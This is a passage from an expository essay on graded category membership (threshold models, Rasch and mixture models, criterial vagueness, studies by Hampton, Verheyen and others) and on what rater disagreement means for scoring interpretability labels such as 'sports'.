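|---|---|---|
| Whale, porpoise and seal as fish | Too few | They look like fish, which raises typicality |
| Tomato and olive as fruit | Too many | They count as fruit technically but do not resemble typical fruit |
| Sea anemone as an animal, lamprey as a fish | Too many | Raters give unfamiliar things low typicality |
| Orange juice as fruit, fever as a disease | Too few | They are a product or a symptom, and the association raises typicality |
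| Stove and refrigerator as furniture | Too few | They fit better in another category, such as appliances |

He then tested these ideas with 20 University of Chicago students, who went through all 17 lists. They marked the words or things they did not know and sorted the rest into clear members, members "only technically speaking", things that are technically not members but that people may loosely call members, and clear non-members. They also noted whether an item was really a part or associated property of a member, and whether it was a better example of some other category.

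Adding these answers to typicality raised the correlation for the 324 borderline items from 0.85 to 0.90. Unfamiliar items and merely technical members got more yes votes than their typicality predicted, while parts, properties and technical non-members got fewer. Belonging to a rival category made no difference overall, but it reduced yes votes for manufactured things such as furniture. Typicality remained the most important predictor, with a standardised weight of 0.87, against 0.11 for the next largest.

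Hampton acknowledges that he devised the explanations after seeing the outliers. He tested new students in Chicago but reused the same items, so the experiment is a weaker test than one with new items would have been. When he added the Chicago students' own yes rates to the calculation, the correlation rose again, to 0.915, so some of the remaining variation was systematic.

Unfamiliar animals and orange juice do little to undermine the threshold model, because they show only that typicality ratings measure similarity imperfectly. Whales and tomatoes are a bigger problem for it. If people thought whales resembled fish fairly closely and still refused to call them fish, they must have been using some other information. Rips had used invented cases of this kind to argue that membership does not depend primarily on similarity. Hampton suggests instead that people weight the same features differently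 when they judge membership and when they rate typicality. Having a horse for a mother matters a great deal to being a horse, but it does not make a horse typical, since every horse has one. He calls this explanation speculative, and it makes the model harder to refute, because a suitable change of weights could explain almost any outlier.

The Chicago answers are also evidence that people were not applying a biological rule. For fish, the items that some students called members "only technically" tended to be the ones that others called technically not members (correlation 0.59). These included sharks and seahorses, although biologists classify both as fish. The students apparently believed there was a technical answer but didn't agree on what it was.

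### A strict rater and a lenient rater

An average over 30 students cannot show whether each of them had a threshold. Verheyen and colleagues therefore fitted a model that gives every rater a threshold, using the answers of 250 Leuven students on eight categories. They borrowed it from aptitude testing, where it is called the Rasch model:

P(yes) = e^(α(β − θ)) / (1 + e^(α(β − θ)))

β is the item's position on the similarity scale, θ is the rater's threshold, and α sets how steeply the probability of a yes rises. An item exactly at the threshold gets a yes half the time. With α equal to 1, an item two points above the threshold gets a yes 88 per cent of the time. A rater can therefore change an answer without changing their threshold.

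The researchers estimated the item positions from the votes alone and compared them with typicality ratings from 40 other students. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, highest for sports. The researchers also tried a version in which all raters shared one threshold. It predicted that people would contradict themselves as often as they contradicted one another, but the Princeton students had contradicted themselves much less, so some people do seem to be stricter than others.

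The difference matters a great deal for a feature label. Suppose the five texts in the "sports" example have the invented similarities below, and a strict rater has a threshold of 7 while a lenient rater has a threshold of 4. For simplicity, both apply their thresholds consistently.

| Input | Active | Similarity to a typical sport | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | yes | 9.5 | yes | yes |
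| Darts | yes | 6 | no | yes |
| Hiking | yes | 5.5 | no | yes |
| Chess | yes | 5 | no | yes |
| Gardening | no | 1.5 | no | no |

The label's recall is 0.25 with the strict rater, who accepts one of the four active inputs, and 1 with the lenient rater, who accepts all four. Precision is 1 with both. The unit, its activations and the label are the same for both raters, and both know what tennis and chess are. The correlation between answers and activations differs much less than recall does, at 0.74 for the strict rater and 0.82 for the lenient one.

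The earlier vote of ten raters is consistent with this account. If thresholds have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected votes round to 10 for tennis, 6 for darts, 5 for hiking, 4 for chess and 0 for gardening. If each rater's threshold is fixed, four raters accept everything but gardening, one accepts tennis, darts and hiking, one accepts tennis and darts, and four accept only tennis. If a researcher picks three of the ten at random and takes their majority answer on each text, the label's recall is 1 for one third of the possible panels and 0.25 for another third.

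Hiring more raters makes the result more stable, but it does not turn borderline cases into clear ones. If 60 out of 100 people accept darts as a sport, the entry on the graded view is still 0.6, though measured more precisely. The Bayes rule with an error rate of 23 per cent would put it at practically 1, because independent mistakes would be very unlikely to produce such a large majority. If the threshold view is right, the Dawid and Skene correction for raters who say no too easily only moves everyone to a common threshold. That can make scores more comparable, but nothing about sports makes the common threshold correct.

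A researcher also cannot measure a rater's strictness once and apply the correction to every label. Verheyen and colleagues compared the students' thresholds across the eight categories, and 22 of the 28 correlations were statistically significant, but the largest, between furniture and tools, was only 0.34. A person who is strict about furniture is slightly more likely than average to be strict about tools, but the tendency is too weak to support a useful correction.

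### Differences between people and wavering within a person

Hampton concedes that his 1998 analysis, which pools answers across people, cannot separate two possible explanations for a 60 per cent yes rate for chess as a sport. Everybody may be unsure and say yes six times out of ten, or six people in ten may firmly believe chess is a sport while the rest firmly believe it is not. He argues that the group curve should still be a reasonable guide to how individuals think, because the items people disagreed about were also the ones on which individuals changed their answers.

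For the parachute, about half the students would have changed their answer (2 × 0.52 × 0.48) if each had said yes with a probability of 0.52 on each occasion, independently of the first answer, and none would have if all had held firm beliefs. In fact 30 per cent changed their answer, so both wavering and lasting differences contributed. Some students may have remembered their first answers, which would hide part of the wavering.

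The Rasch model separates the two in principle, but it probably exaggerates the wavering. For items in the middle of the typicality scale, it gives people an average chance of 26 per cent of departing from their own likelier answer. This figure is not directly comparable with the 22 per cent of answers that changed at Princeton, because two answers differ from each other more often than one answer departs from the likelier choice. Someone with a 77 per cent chance of saying yes says no 23 per cent of the time, but when asked twice gives two different answers 35 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts more changes than the students made, though memory may have kept their answers steady.

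People may also differ in more than where they set their thresholds on a single scale. If they differed only in their thresholds, anyone who accepted chess as a sport would also accept darts, which is closer to a typical sport. Colour judgments do follow this pattern. In an experiment Hampton reports on shades between blue and purple, people broke the expected order only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. But he also mentions an unpublished study of ordinary categories in which people's answers on two borderline items were practically independent. Some people may attend to different properties of a sport, and in the 2019 retest, Verheyen and colleagues traced some changed answers to people who had switched criteria between sessions.

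A score therefore depends more on the choice of rater when answers to different items are more strongly correlated. With fixed thresholds on one scale, 40 per cent of raters in the "sports" example accept darts, hiking and chess, and 40 per cent reject all three. If the answers were independent but each item kept the same number of yes votes, only 12 per cent would accept all three and 12 per cent would reject them all, so a recall of 1 or 0.25 from a single rater would be much less common.

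## Membership as a separate question from typicality

The threshold model derives typicality and membership from the same similarity. Its critics think something other than resemblance determines membership, and Hampton concedes that they are right about grandmothers. A woman is a grandmother if and only if she is the mother of a parent. The typical grandmother has white hair and a rocking chair and bakes cookies. A childless woman may fit that picture perfectly without being a grandmother, while a marathon runner with a new grandchild is one even if she doesn't fit it at all. People could rate both women on a ten-point scale, but the ratings would not measure degrees of being a grandmother, because membership in that category has no degrees.

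The critics can also explain why typicality predicts yes votes so well. Members of a category usually resemble one another, so resemblance is good evidence of membership. But resemblance need not be what makes something a member. White hair, for example, is evidence that a woman is a grandmother, but it doesn't make her one.

### Better and worse odd numbers

Many psychologists had taken graded ratings as a sign that a category has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman tested whether categories with definitions also produce graded ratings in *What some concepts might not be* (1983). They used four everyday categories from earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that supposedly have exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

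In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was of its category, as in a 1973 experiment by Rosch. The ratings were graded for both kinds of category. In the second, people were faster to verify that an item belonged to its category when it was a better example, again for both kinds. In the third, the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged that membership in "odd number" and the other defined categories was not a matter of degree, but they still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

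Graded ratings and faster answers are therefore not evidence of graded membership. But the experiments don't show that "fruit" or "sport" has a hidden definition, and they do little to undermine the Princeton results, because McCloskey and Glucksberg had asked their students about membership itself. To explain their results, Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory, in which people have a concept and a separate procedure for identifying its members. The ratings would reflect the procedure. For example, someone may know exactly what makes a number odd and still recognise 7 as odd more readily than 447.

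Yes-or-no answers can also be wrong in this way. The psychologist Gary Lupyan found that educated adults often say that scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, are not triangles, and that some classify 798 as an odd number. According to *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), people made these mistakes with and without time pressure, even if they could state the full rule. Almost all adults understand that only the last digit determines whether a number is odd or even, according to Barncard's *Even or odd* (2013), a University of Wisconsin news article about the research.

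A share of yes votes can measure degree of membership only if there is a separate reason to think that the category is graded. If one rater in ten says that 798 is not even, its membership in the even numbers is still 1, not 0.9.

### The apple and the bully

Hampton describes two further reasons, besides the robin and the penguin, that Osherson and Smith gave in 1997 for separating typicality from membership. Both rest on the idea that typicality has no maximum, whereas membership stops at 1. In the first, an apple that matches the ideal apple in every respect and is also a perfect red is an even better example of "red apple" than of "apple". If it is round and shiny as well, it is a better example still of "round shiny red apple", and so on for every further adjective that fits. The second concerns words such as "bully" and "giant", whose best examples are extreme rather than average. Someone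 who is already fully a bully can always become more aggressive, and so more typical.

Hampton replies, as he did with the piano notes, that one scale can support both judgments. For example, e^x has no upper limit and e^x / (1 + e^x) never exceeds 1, but x determines both. He adds that the apple argument compares one apple with a series of different concepts. Any single concept has only a finite description in memory, so some apple may be as typical of it as an apple can be. For bullies and giants, he accepts that the underlying scale must include closeness to an ideal as well as similarity to an average.

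The reply refutes the argument from different ranges, but the example of grandmothers shows that judgments of membership and typicality do not always have a common source. For categories such as fish or furniture, one can test this by looking for reversals, in which one item is more typical of a category than another but less likely to belong to it.

### Pizzas, coins and a bird that became an insect

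Lance Rips went looking for reversals in 1989. In a study that Hampton describes, he asked people to imagine a round object with a diameter halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Quarters hardly vary in size, but pizzas vary a great deal. One group decided which of the two the object was, another which it was more similar to, and another which it was more typical of. Averaged over several such pairs of a fixed and a variable category, the answers were:

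| Question | Fixed category, such as quarter | Variable category, such as pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Which is it? | 37% | 63% |
| Which is it more similar to? | 69% | 31% |
| Which is it more typical of? | 54% | 46% |

Most people judged the object to be a pizza, though most said it was more similar to a quarter. Category judgments differed less from typicality judgments, because people were almost evenly split on whether the object was more typical of pizzas or quarters. Smith and Sloman later found that category and similarity judgments favored opposite answers only when people thought aloud as they decided.

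Hampton mainly objects that different categories can have different thresholds. Suppose an object needs a similarity of 9 out of 10 to count as a quarter but only 4 to count as a pizza. An object with a similarity of 6 to quarters and 5 to pizzas is more like a quarter, but it passes only the threshold for pizzas. People can learn from examples how much a category varies, so they don't need a definition to set these thresholds.

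In Rips's other study, participants read about a creature that began with a birdlike form and came to look like an insect. If hazardous chemicals had caused the change, people judged the creature more similar to an insect and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. If the change was a normal part of growing up, they judged the young, birdlike form more typical of a bird but more likely to be an insect. Hampton accepts that different thresholds cannot explain these results, because changing only the cause of the transformation changed the category people chose.

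Hampton criticises the method. Each participant answered all three questions about a story, and may have felt that the experimenter didn't want the same answer three times. In the chemical version, people could classify the creature only once, so nobody could say that it had been a bird and was now an insect. They also often disagreed about what it was. The membership question asked how likely the creature was to be a bird, as if some fact were missing, while the other questions asked for a direct judgment. These are good reasons to replicate the study, but none of them accounts for the reversal, and Hampton treats it as an apparent counterexample to his model.

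His own results suggest otherwise. He told people about an animal with two zebra parents that was fed a special diet and came to look and behave just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Equally few agreed that a fruit from an orange tree was an orange when it looked and tasted like a lemon. If most people judged membership by parentage, far more should have said yes, although some may have believed that a diet could change an animal's species. Hidden facts such as parentage seem to influence membership judgments without always deciding them.

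### Counting the ways to sharpen a word

Kamp and Partee (1995) separated typicality from membership on logical grounds. In the fuzzy logic that Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1965, statements can be partly true, and "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts. If hiking is a sport to degree 0.5, then "hiking is a sport" and "hiking is not a sport" are both half true. The contradiction "hiking is a sport and is not a sport" is then also half true, although it should be plainly false.

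Kamp and Partee avoid this by considering all the admissible ways of making a vague word precise. Each of these sharpenings keeps the clear cases as they are and puts every borderline case either in or out of the category. No sharpening puts hiking both in and out, so the contradiction is false whether or not one counts hiking as a member. An item's degree of membership is the share of admissible sharpenings that include it.

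In the "sports" example, tennis is clearly in and gardening clearly out, but darts, hiking and chess are undecided. There are eight ways to divide these three into sports and non-sports, and each activity counts as a sport in four of them, so all three would have a membership of 0.5. Kamp and Partee therefore admit only sharpenings that respect an ordering. If darts is more of a sport than hiking, and hiking more than chess, any sharpening that includes hiking must include darts, and any that includes chess must include both. Only four remain: none of the three, darts alone, darts and hiking, or all three. Darts is in three of the four, hiking in two and chess in one, so their degrees are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

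The ten raters gave 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead. The method can also produce those numbers if the sharpening with none of the activities and the one with all of them each have a weight of 0.4, and the other two each have a weight of 0.1. As Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues note in *Measuring Graded Membership* (2017), Kamp and Partee conceded that their conditions did not determine a single set of degrees.

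The method gives robins and penguins the same membership, since every sharpening of "bird" includes both. Kamp and Partee conclude that typicality needs a separate account. Hampton replies that the method needs two new boundaries, one on each side of the borderline region, and that these are as vague as the original one. He also asks where the ordering comes from. Tall men can be ordered by height, but only similarity to typical fruit seems to explain why people accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins and olives. This is the stronger objection, because it makes membership depend on similarity again. Douven and colleagues read Kamp and Partee as ordering items by similarity to the best examples from the start. On that reading, Kamp and Partee are much closer to Hampton than he suggests.

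The threshold model can also handle the contradictory statement that hiking is and is not a sport. A person has only one threshold on a given occasion, and hiking cannot be both above and below it. People who disagree about whether hiking is a sport will therefore all reject the statement.

People also do not always follow the logic that Kamp and Partee wanted to protect. In one of Hampton's experiments, 60 per cent of participants said that mushrooms are vegetables and nobody said that they are fruit, yet everyone agreed that they belong to "fruits or vegetables". A researcher therefore cannot calculate people's votes on a label containing "or" from their votes on its parts, and has to ask about the whole label.

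### The test on blue and green

Colour is good for testing Kamp and Partee's degrees because colour scientists have maps on which the distance between two shades roughly matches how different they look. Decock and Douven showed in 2014 how to use such a map to determine which degrees are correct. Choosing one typical blue and one typical green, then assigning every other shade to whichever is nearer, gives one sharpening of "blue". Many shades are equally good examples of blue, so choosing other pairs gives other sharpenings. A shade's degree of blueness is the share of sharpenings in which it is classed as blue.

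Douven and colleagues first had 252 people click on typical blues and greens in images showing a wide range of colours. They kept the half of the clicks nearest the centre of each cluster and showed a sample of those shades to 290 new people, who picked out the most typical. The researchers then drew 1,000 points from each of the resulting regions of typical shades and calculated degrees of blueness from all one million pairs. The same 290 people also saw individual patches from series of 14 that ran from blue to green, and had to call each patch blue or green. The share who called a patch blue served as its observed degree of blueness.

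In the table, the midpoint is the position in the series where the degree of blueness is one half. Each deviation is the sum of squared differences between predicted degrees and votes.

| Series | Predicted midpoint | Observed midpoint | Deviation from its own votes | Smallest deviation from another series' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
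| 3 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 0.38 | 1.49 |

Each prediction fitted its own series best, even though series 1 and 2 were close together on the colour map. The typical error was about 8 percentage points for series 1 and 16 for series 3. In series 3, the predicted degree dropped from 0.82 to 0.08 between the seventh and eighth patches, while the votes changed only about half as steeply. The fit is still good for a method with no adjustable numbers. Hampton's threshold model predicts an S-shaped curve but not where it begins or ends.

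Another experiment, with 254 people, repeated the blue-or-green question and also used sliders from 0 to 100. Overall, the predictions fitted the forced choices better than the slider ratings. One likely reason is that the calculation also treated every shade as either blue or green, though some patches looked closer to purple or turquoise. The participants used their own screens, and the researchers tested only these two colours.

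The experiments support the idea that the share of yes votes can measure a real degree of membership. They do not support separating membership from typicality, because the predictions started from people's choices of typical shades. Applying the method to a label such as "sports" would require a map of activities as good as the map of colours.

### Boundaries nobody can know

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries. On his view, Hampton explains, a man becomes tall at an exact height, but nobody knows what that height is. Being unsure whether a man of 1.70 metres is tall is like being unsure whether he is above the average height for a man of thirty, which is an exact number whether or not anyone has measured it.

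The view that there is a sharp boundary has a considerable advantage in dealing with an ancient paradox. A man one metre tall is not tall, and adding a tenth of a millimetre to the height of a man who is not tall never seems to make him tall. Repeating that step often enough leads to the conclusion that no man is tall. On this view, one of the steps is false, so the argument fails without any change to ordinary logic.

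In 1999 Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson asked people for the smallest height that counts as tall and the largest that counts as not tall, and the answers left a gap between the two. The same gap appeared when they asked about being above average, which has a boundary that people don't know. The researchers took the similarity as support for Williamson's view that "tall" also has an unknown boundary. Hampton considers this weak evidence, because the two judgments differ in many other ways.

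His stronger objection is that nothing explains how the word "tall" became attached to one exact height. If Scots and New Zealanders draw the line in different places, either a whole country is wrong about its own word or each dialect has its own hidden boundary, and the same reasoning leads to a separate boundary for every speaker. A defender can consistently answer that usage might fix a boundary in ways too complicated to trace, but that answer doesn't help anyone find the boundary.

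If Williamson is right, every fit judgment is correct or incorrect, and a label has one true recall. When raters disagree about chess, some of them would be mistaken, as the error view implies. But nobody could know the correct answers for borderline items, so nobody could measure the raters' error rate on them, even with a larger panel.

### Prime numbers and sports references

Suppose a unit has the label "contains a prime number", and six out of ten raters say yes to a text whose only number is 91. Since 91 is 7 times 13, the correct entry in the concept vector is 0, not 0.6. If several raters reject a text containing 2 because primes are usually odd, the correct entry is still 1. A researcher can calculate the correct entries, or treat the votes as noisy evidence and combine them with Bayes' rule.

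Six out of ten raters also say yes to the text about darts, but no calculation shows that the other four are wrong. Unless Williamson is right, there is no correct answer of 0 or 1 for the researcher to find.

An everyday word can have an agreed rule. For example, someone who says that a penguin does not fit the label "birds" is mistaken. A researcher can also set a rule, for instance by telling raters to count any activity with a national governing body as a sport. If chess has one, a rater who rejects chess is mistaken. The resulting score applies to the label together with the rule, so the researcher should publish both. Someone who sees only the word "sports" will not know that it covers chess, and the unit itself may not fit the rule.

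Even the label about prime numbers needs some instructions, because the definition of a prime doesn't settle what it means for a text to contain one. Raters may disagree about whether a text that spells out "seven" or gives a date contains a prime number, just as they may disagree about whether "a ballpark figure" is a sports reference.

Explaining the supposed rule to raters who disagree can show which kind of category a label names. A person who called 798 odd should change their answer when reminded that only the last digit matters. No similar reminder would correct someone who rejects chess as a sport, unless they already accept a rule that includes it.

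## Raters who apply different criteria

Someone may reject chess as a sport because they think a sport has to be physically demanding, even if they aren't strict in general and accept hiking without hesitation. Someone else may think a sport needs rules and competition, and accept chess but not hiking. Making either person more lenient would not change which activity they consider the better candidate.

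Verheyen and colleagues describe three people who disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports. One believes that sports are competitive and gamelike, while the other two count only activities that take physical effort. Those two may still disagree about hiking, because one of them requires more effort. Philosophers use "criterial vagueness" for differences in what people look for and "degree vagueness" for differences in how much of it they require. The threshold model covers only degree vagueness. Criterial vagueness is subtler than the ambiguity of a word such as "bank", because people who apply different criteria for sports still agree about tennis and most other cases.

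### Ten votes, two explanations

Vote totals cannot show whether raters differ in their thresholds or in their criteria. The table shows how two invented panels of ten raters judged whether the five texts from the earlier example fit the label "sports". One is the earlier panel with fixed thresholds, where all the raters use the same criterion. On the other, six raters look for rules and competition, and four look for physical effort.

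| Panel | Raters | Tennis | Darts | Hiking | Chess | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One criterion | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| One criterion | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| One criterion | 4 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Two criteria: rules | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Two criteria: rules | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
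| Two criteria: rules | 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Two criteria: effort | 4 | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Both panels produce the same vote totals as before, and so the same concept vector. On the one-criterion panel, stricter raters say yes to fewer texts, but all the raters rank the texts in the same order: tennis, darts, hiking, chess.

On the two-criteria panel, seven of the ten raters break that order. Three accept chess but not hiking, and four accept hiking but not darts. Each group still fits an order of its own. For raters who look for rules, tennis and darts come first, then chess, then hiking, while for raters who look for effort, hiking comes before darts and chess.

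### A model with hidden groups

Real answers are never this tidy, because people waver. Verheyen and Storms therefore used a model that allows for some inconsistency. It extends the Rasch model, which gives every rater a threshold on one shared scale, by letting the scale differ between hidden groups of raters. The probability that person p says yes to item i is:

P(yes) = e^(α_g(β_ig − θ_p)) / (1 + e^(α_g(β_ig − θ_p)))

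As before, β is the item's position, θ is the person's threshold and α is the steepness. The model now also includes g, the person's group, which nobody observes directly. Each group has its own steepness and item positions, and items that better meet a group's criterion have higher positions for that group.

People in the same group share every item position and can differ only in their thresholds. The model is called a mixture model because it treats the sample as a mixture of such groups. It uses only the yes-or-no answers. The software searches for groups and item positions that make those answers probable, then assigns each person to their most likely group.

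In the sports category, hiking had a position of −1.25 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, while darts had positions of 0.38 and −0.95. A person in the first group with a threshold of 0 and, for illustration, a steepness of 1 would accept hiking as a sport 22 per cent of the time and darts 59 per cent of the time. A person in the second group with the same threshold and steepness would accept hiking 61 per cent of the time and darts 28 per cent of the time.

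Adding groups nearly always improves the fit, so the researchers chose the number of groups with the BIC, an index that falls as fit improves and rises with every extra parameter, so lower values are better. Each additional group adds 24 item positions to the model, and a few eccentric raters are not enough to justify that.

### What the Leuven students meant

Verheyen and Storms applied the model to the Leuven students' answers on all eight categories, the same data that had earlier supported a single scale. One group was enough for fruits, furniture and vegetables, where the students seem to have differed only in their thresholds. The other five categories needed more than one group. The last column of the table gives the chance that two randomly chosen students belong to the same group, which is the sum of the squared group shares.

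| Category | Groups | Share of students in each | Correlation between the groups' item positions | Chance of sharing a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 | 50% |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 | 50% |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 | 60% |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 | 67% |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 | 36% |

The two groups agreed about most items. For sports, they differed clearly only on chess, billiards, hiking and darts. The one-group model predicted acceptance rates for these items that fell between the two groups' actual rates and so matched neither. Yet sports was the category in which positions on a single scale had matched typicality ratings best. A good overall fit to the threshold model can therefore hide disagreement about criteria on the borderline items.

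To identify the criteria, the researchers used lists of attributes that other students considered important for each category. Five more students marked which attributes applied to which items, and the researchers condensed the results into a few independent dimensions. Both sports groups placed items higher if they involved physical activity. One group also placed activities higher if they were played indoors, by rules or individually, which favours darts over hiking. For fish, the smaller group tended to accept oysters and clams, which live under water but look nothing like a typical fish. The larger group rejected them and considered whales better candidates.

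### Changing criteria within a month

People do not always keep to one criterion. The sixty students in the 2019 retest by Verheyen and colleagues answered 132 questions in each session. Three of the categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were ad hoc categories, which people put together for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house or means of transport between Brussels and London. The students changed 16 per cent of their answers on the ordinary categories and 19 per cent on the ad hoc ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone answered consistently on only eight items, all of them clear members, such as goldfish and hammer.

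The researchers combined these answers with those of about 250 earlier participants per category. They entered each student's two sessions into the mixture model as if they came from different people. The model assigned 73 per cent of the students to a different group the second time for at least one of the six categories.

That figure is high partly because every student had six chances to switch. The switches reported for each category add up to 67 out of a possible 360, so on average about one student in five switched in a given category. The number ranged from 7 students for transport to 17 for tools, with 14 for sports.

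Even this is probably higher than for categories in general, because the researchers chose categories already known to divide people into two groups. Some students may also have switched groups by chance, since someone with a constant criterion who wavers on darts and hiking could end up in a different group. Most switchers had a high probability of belonging to a group in one session and a low probability in the other, so they were not simply on the boundary between the groups. But that does not show how many switches wavering alone would produce.

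A rater who changes their answer about whether chess is a sport may have been thinking of competition one month and exercise the next. Asking the same rater twice therefore cannot show that an answer was careless, and sorting raters into permanent types would not remove all differences in criteria.

### Older and younger raters

Some differences in criteria depend on characteristics of the raters, such as age. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, gave the same eight categories to 1,868 adults in Flanders and compared people under 62 with older people. Their model matches people by threshold, which reflects how lenient they are. If equally lenient people in the two age groups accept an item at different rates, the item must have a different position for each group.

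Older people tended to be more lenient. The researchers ran separate analyses for men, women, and a subset of women matched for education, and the difference was reliable in all three only for fish and vegetables. For vegetables, the difference was about 0.45 on the model's scale, enough to raise the chance of a yes from 50 to 61 per cent.

Older and younger people placed an average of 2.92 of the 24 items in a category differently, compared with 0.02 when the researchers divided simulated participants at random. Older men were more inclined than younger men to count hunting as a sport, and older women were less inclined than younger women to count aerobics. Otherwise the two age groups ordered the items almost identically, with correlations above 0.99. Replacing young raters with older ones would probably change the votes on a few texts and, for some labels, how readily raters accept texts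 in general, but not the overall ranking.

### How often two people share a concept

Celeste Kidd's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, found much more variety with a different method. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or one American politician. Each person then answered 36 questions, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and saw every question twice. The two answers matched 88 per cent of the time.

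The researchers grouped people by their answers, using a method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. It keeps the number small, adding a group only if inconsistency in each person's own answers cannot explain the differences between people. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of sharing a concept for animals, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for politicians.

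Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement of 50 per cent between different people, apparently far below the 88 per cent within one person. The two numbers are hard to compare, because the 50 per cent must measure something other than the share of matching answers. When a question has two possible answers, two people picked at random agree about half the time even if the group is evenly split, yet the reported average for some words was as low as 33 per cent.

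In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?". The method found 6 to 11 concepts per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. These questions are closer to fit judgments, but the grouping method has no thresholds, so two people who picture the same finch may land in different groups because one applies the word "smart" more readily. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have differed over the features rather than the animals. They also think more questions would have revealed more concepts, so the counts depend on the test and are not the total number of concepts people have of a finch.

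In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would share their answer. The average guess stayed near two thirds whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent. So a rater who rejects hiking because it has no rules will usually assume that most others would reject it too, and researchers cannot count on raters to report that a label is ambiguous.

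### Whether the groups are real

A statistical model can find groups in a population that has none. Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, simulated test answers from a single group but gave each question its own steepness. A mixture model that assumed the same steepness for all questions then needed more than one group to fit the answers. The Leuven model also assumes equal steepness within each group. An unusual spread of thresholds can also produce false groups.

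Even the reversal of hiking and darts could arise this way. Suppose both have a position of 0 on one shared scale, but hiking has a steepness of 0.5 and darts a steepness of 2. A strict rater with a threshold of 1 would accept hiking 38 per cent of the time and darts 12 per cent. A lenient rater with a threshold of −1 would accept hiking 62 per cent of the time and darts 88 per cent. The two raters would rank the items in opposite orders, although they use the same criterion. Refitting the Leuven answers with a separate steepness for each item would be a good test of whether the groups still appear.

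Hampton raises a different objection in his chapter of Marques and Wikforss's collection *Shifting Concepts* (2020). He accepts that dividing the students into groups improved the fit, but thinks the evidence about which criteria each group used is weak. Verheyen and Storms inferred the criteria afterwards from attributes that other people had listed, and never asked the students what they thought made something a sport.

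Hampton and Alessia Passanisi asked people directly in a 2016 study and did not find the expected link. Students rated how typical various items were of a category and how important various features were for membership. Pairs of students who agreed about which sports were typical agreed no more than other pairs about which features mattered. Random answering cannot explain this, because the similarities between students on each task persisted when the researchers repeated it a week or two later. In a later experiment, 188 students in Sicily did the two tasks one after the other. The correlation between how similar students were on one task and how similar they were on the other was only 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 when the tasks were about different categories.

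Hampton also describes a more favourable result from a 2018 study he did with Farah Djalal and colleagues. Participants listed properties of a category, as if explaining the word to someone who did not know it, and then picked out its members from a set of pictures. A person's list predicted their own choices better than it predicted other people's. The advantage held against more than 98 per cent of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.

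Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, collected short definitions from 125 people and converted them into numerical representations of their meaning. These representations predicted a person's own membership judgments with 63 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the highest achievable accuracy was about 89 per cent because people were not fully consistent in their own judgments. This is weaker evidence for personal criteria than the 2018 study, since a definition may predict its writer's answers through content that everyone shares.

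The evidence that people differ in lasting ways is stronger than the evidence that they fall into any particular set of groups. In experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, which Hampton reviews, people's typicality rankings correlated at about 0.8 with their own rankings from a day or more earlier, but only at 0.3 to 0.6 with another person's. Verheyen and Storms concede that their method may sort people into separate groups when their emphasis actually varies continuously. Some people may care mostly about effort, others mostly about rules, and many about both to varying degrees. Even then, a single scale would misdescribe their votes, because they would not all put hiking and darts in the same order.

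### What a majority vote reports

If two groups apply different criteria and the members of each agree about a text, a majority vote gives the larger group's answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that 79 per cent of people reject oysters as fish and 21 per cent accept them, in line with the sizes of the two Leuven groups. A panel of nine random raters would reject oysters by majority vote 98 per cent of the time. Hiring more raters would make the larger group's answer even more likely. Combining the votes with Bayes' rule does not help, because it treats the smaller group's answers as mistakes.

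For sports, the groups are almost equal. If all of the 51 per cent accept darts and all of the 49 per cent reject it, a panel of nine will accept darts 52 per cent of the time. Two research teams could then score the same label on the same unit with careful raters and get different results because one panel had five people who look for rules and the other had four.

If the groups are not united, the majority vote may match a concept that no rater holds. On the two-criteria panel of ten, tennis, darts and hiking each received at least half the votes, but no rater accepted exactly those three.

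The score can also mislead. Suppose a unit is active on the texts about tennis and hiking and inactive on the other three. The four raters who look for effort accept exactly those two texts, so the label "sports" has perfect recall and precision by their judgments. If a text counts as sports only when more than half the raters accept it, the panel accepts tennis and darts, and recall and precision are both 0.5. The label then looks poor, even though it perfectly describes the unit as four of the ten raters understand the word "sports".

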